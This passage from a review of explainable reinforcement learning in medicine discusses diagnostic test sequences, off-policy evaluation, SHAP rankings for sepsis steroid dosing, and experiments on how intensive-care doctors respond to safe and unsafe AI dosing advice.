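Muyama and colleagues call the sequences self-explanatory and compare them to a clinician's reasoning. One advantage of a sequence over a saliency map or a list of Shapley values is that it contains all the information the agent had about the patient, so a result the agent never requested cannot have influenced the diagnosis.

The sequence of tests an agent requests is a complete record of the evidence available to it, but only partly explains its diagnosis. The agent may have ignored some of the results, and the sequence does not show which cut-offs it applied, why it chose each test, or why it stopped when it did.

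In one lupus agent with short sequences, the most common route to a false diagnosis of lupus was a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, then a positive test for anti-dsDNA antibodies, then the diagnosis. Those two results are not enough under the scoring system, so a doctor who knows the criteria could see that the agent had stopped too early. Someone who does not know them might find the sequence plausible, because anti-dsDNA antibodies are among the strongest signs of lupus.

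The agent may have stopped because stopping had a higher expected reward, not because it misjudged the evidence. Suppose the two results make lupus 95% likely. Naming it then has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If 13 more tests at about 0.009 points each would make the diagnosis certain, requesting them would have an expected reward of 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, even before discounting. Comparing the Q-values for "name lupus" and "request another test" could reveal this, but the sequence of tests does not.

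A researcher can test whether the agent used a result by changing it and rerunning the agent. For the man with anaemia, changing the neutrophil value to 0 should change the diagnosis to "unspecified anaemia". Changing the red cell size from 103 to 90 should make the agent request a different test next. If neither edit has an effect, the sequence is a plausible but unfaithful explanation.

### Questions about HIV drugs

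Hickling and colleagues reviewed one medical study, which concerns treatment, although they describe it as diagnosing HIV patients. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) trained a DQN to recommend drugs for people who already have HIV. Its six inputs are the numbers of healthy and infected cells of two types, the amount of free virus and the strength of the immune response. It can recommend either of two types of drug, both or neither.

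The researchers built an interface called PolicyExplainer, which uses a decision tree to answer three kinds of question:

- **Why this drug?** It shows the conditions on the patient's route through the tree.
- **Why not that drug?** It finds the most similar patient state in which the agent would recommend the other drug, and shows the conditions for both.
- **When do you recommend this drug?** It shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

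The tree matched at least 99% of the agent's choices, but Mishra and colleagues measured this on the same states they used to build it. The six inputs vary continuously, and the researchers had used the importance score from HIGHLIGHTS to reduce them to 568 states. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tree matches the agent for patients whose states fall between those 568.

Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines reviewed the interface over several weeks while a member of the team operated it. They found it easy to understand, and two said the questions helped them consider alternatives. One wanted to see confidence values instead of Q-values. The review did not measure whether the experts could predict the agent's recommendations or recognise a bad one.

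### Estimating the benefit of a treatment policy

A hospital can't try out an untested agent, so researchers estimate the value of its policy from records of patients whose doctors followed a different policy. This is called *off-policy evaluation*.

One approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. Such patients quickly become scarce. If doctors choose the agent's preferred dose half the time, only about one patient in a thousand will have received it at ten decisions in a row. Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, uses a version of the Bellman equation with the agent's choice of next action:

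Q(state, action) = reward + γ × Q(next state, action the agent would take)

A program repeatedly fits this equation to the records until the values stop changing. This method uses every patient's records, but the values are guesses wherever doctors never tried the agent's choice.

Both approaches can also mistake the severity of an illness for the effect of a treatment, because doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. Some studies plot the death rate against the difference between the doctor's dose and the agent's. The curve is often U-shaped, with the fewest deaths where the two doses agree, but this is not reliable evidence that the agent's policy is good. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that a policy of giving no treatment produces a similar curve, because patients who received low doses were less ill to begin with.

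### Records that change the estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for individual records that have a large effect on the estimate. A record here is one step of one patient's treatment, consisting of the patient's condition, the treatment, the reward and the condition that followed. Its influence is the change in the estimate when the program leaves it out:

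Influence = |estimate without the record − full estimate| / |full estimate|

If the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.40 without one record, that record has an influence of 20%. For some types of evaluation, the researchers derived formulas that give the exact influence without repeating the whole calculation for each record. The program then does one of three things:

1. If no record has an influence above a set limit, such as 5%, it reports that the estimate looks stable.
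2. If some records exceed the limit, it shows them to a doctor, who judges whether they are typical of real patients.
3. If an influential record leads to a condition in which no similar patient received the agent's preferred treatment, it reports that the data cannot support an estimate.

The researchers first tested this on simulated cancer patients, for whom they could calculate a policy's true value. When the program flagged nothing, the estimate was within 1% of the true value. In a case with too little data, the estimate was off by 38%, and the program correctly reported that it could not evaluate the policy.

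They then used intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy was not a deep network. It recommended whatever treatment was most common among the 50 most similar patients. The evaluation used 6,863 records from 346 patients, and the program flagged six of the records. In one, which had an influence of 29%, a patient's blood pressure appeared to plunge, yet the patient received no treatment. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and judged the reading to be an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another record, the time of a treatment seemed to be wrong. After the researchers corrected these two records, neither was still influential.

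Unlike D'BEAST, which traced a car's decisions to its training, this method explains the estimate of a policy's value, not the policy's choices. It is much better at finding isolated errors than widespread bias. If doctors consistently gave higher doses to sicker patients, thousands of records would each distort the estimate slightly and none would stand out. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an estimate can fail in many ways that their method does not detect.

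### Shapley values for a steroid policy

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a deep network to choose daily steroid doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors disagree about when steroids help. The network took 17 inputs, chose among ten dose levels, and learned from the records of 3,070 intensive-care patients. The reward was +1 if the patient survived and −1 if they died. The researchers also tested a version with small daily rewards for improvements in organ function and blood sugar.

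The training algorithm, conservative Q-learning, lowers the Q-values of doses that are rare in the records, so the network is less likely to favour treatments with little evidence for them. The resulting policy gave steroids less often than the doctors had. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its value at 1.94, compared with 1.84 for the doctors. The policy also scored higher than the doctors in 372 patients from a second database.

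The estimate of 1.84 for the doctors' own treatment looks far too high. Since 38.6% of their patients died, the average reward for survival was about 0.614 − 0.386 ≈ 0.23. Even if every patient had also earned the maximum daily reward of 0.15 for seven days, the average would be only 1.28. This is a reason to doubt the estimate of 1.94 for the agent's treatment as well.

Zhang and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to rank the inputs by their effect on the dose. They found that sex, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate were important for both the agent and the doctors. They take this as a sign that the policy uses information clinicians would recognise, but state that it does not show what causes patients to recover.

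Such a ranking can show which inputs affect the recommendations most. This can reveal surprises, such as a large effect of the patient's sex on the dose, which a doctor might want explained. But the ranking can't show whether the effect makes medical sense. Suppose one policy gives 200 mg of steroids only when blood pressure is low, and another gives 200 mg only when it isn't low. Blood pressure has equally large Shapley values in both, so the two policies have the same ranking, although at least one must be wrong for any given patient.

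The similarity to the doctors' ranking is also weak evidence that the policy is good, because the agent learned from the doctors' decisions and its training algorithm discouraged it from departing from them. If the doctors gave steroids to the wrong patients, a policy that repeated their mistakes could have a very similar ranking.

### Dose suggestions for 86 doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), a study from Imperial College London, tested how doctors respond to advice about treating sepsis. It used the AI Clinician, a well-known 2018 system that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The system learned from the records of 17,083 patients, but it is not a deep network. It sorts patients into 750 groups, or discrete states, and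 has a recommendation for each one. The study is therefore evidence about how doctors respond to this kind of advice, but it did not test whether anyone can explain a deep network to them.

The 86 intensive-care doctors had a median of 11 years of clinical experience. Each of them read 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose both doses for the next hour. The cases came with one of four kinds of information:

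- the patient's data alone
- the data and the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and the AI Clinician's suggested doses
- the data, the suggested doses and an explanation that listed five important measurements

Every doctor saw all four kinds of information, and different doctors saw the same patient with different kinds, so the researchers could compare how the doses for one patient varied with the information given. The table shows the average change from the doses that doctors chose with the patient's data alone.

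| Added information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | p | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI suggestion and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI suggestions significantly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding the explanation did not change it further. Doctors spent about the same time on each case, 79 to 83 seconds, whatever information they had. The measure counts a change in either direction, and no one knows the best dose for these patients, so the results do not show whether the prescriptions got better or worse.

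Doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the suggested dose was lower than they would normally give, and varied more when it was higher.

Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. Senior doctors gave them an average of 1.97 and the others gave them 2.22. Neither these ratings nor a doctor's general attitude to AI predicted how closely the doctor had followed the explained suggestions.

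The explanation was weak, which may be why it had so little effect. It listed the five measurements closest to the average for the patient's group. This explains why the patient belongs in the group, but not why the group should receive a particular dose. For example, temperature could come first on the list because the patient's exactly matches the group's average, even if temperature has no bearing on the dose. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem medically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues also say that the AI suggestions alone may already have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

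### Safe and unsafe advice at the bedside

Doctors need an explanation more when they are about to follow bad advice than when they are following good advice. The same group tested this situation with 38 doctors in a simulated intensive-care ward, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. They reported the doctors' decisions and eye movements in separate papers, but both come from this one experiment.

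Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing advice on a large screen. The researchers invented the advice. For four of the patients it was safe, and for two it was a dangerous overdose or underdose. Four explanations appeared beside it:

- a sentence comparing the Q-values of the suggested dose and its alternatives
- the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death
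- the five most important measurements
- the three most influential training examples

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the eye-tracking results. The glasses worked properly for only 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the advice itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

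The doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour. They rated the training examples by far the lowest, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but paid them more attention than any other explanation relative to the space they took up on the screen. This may be because the training examples contained the most text, and the mismatch shows that attention does not measure usefulness either.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. When asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the suggested dose automatically, the doctors said yes for 83% of the unsafe suggestions and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for unsafe suggestions, but that figure, unlike the 29%, also includes doctors who asked for a second opinion.

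| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Would stop unsafe advice | 83% |
| Would stop unsafe advice or asked for a second opinion | 92% |
| Would stop safe advice | 29% |
| Asked for a second opinion after unsafe advice | 57% |
| Asked for a second opinion after safe advice | 36% |
| Changed their prescription after seeing any advice | 46% |

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried three times to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a dangerous dose that they had been about to stop. Junior doctors were more likely than senior ones to ask for a second opinion (70% compared with 28%), which would probably have prevented most of the remaining errors.

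Doctors may do much worse when bad advice is less obvious. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and other doctors in a pilot test agreed with the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" labels 93% of the time. In a study of 50 general practitioners cited by Nagendran and colleagues (2023), only 10% rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

The experiment also can't show whether explanations help doctors reject bad advice. Every doctor saw explanations, so there was no comparison group. More importantly, the explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't have alerted a doctor to a dangerous dose, and doctors lost nothing by ignoring them. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an experiment with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice would each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none.
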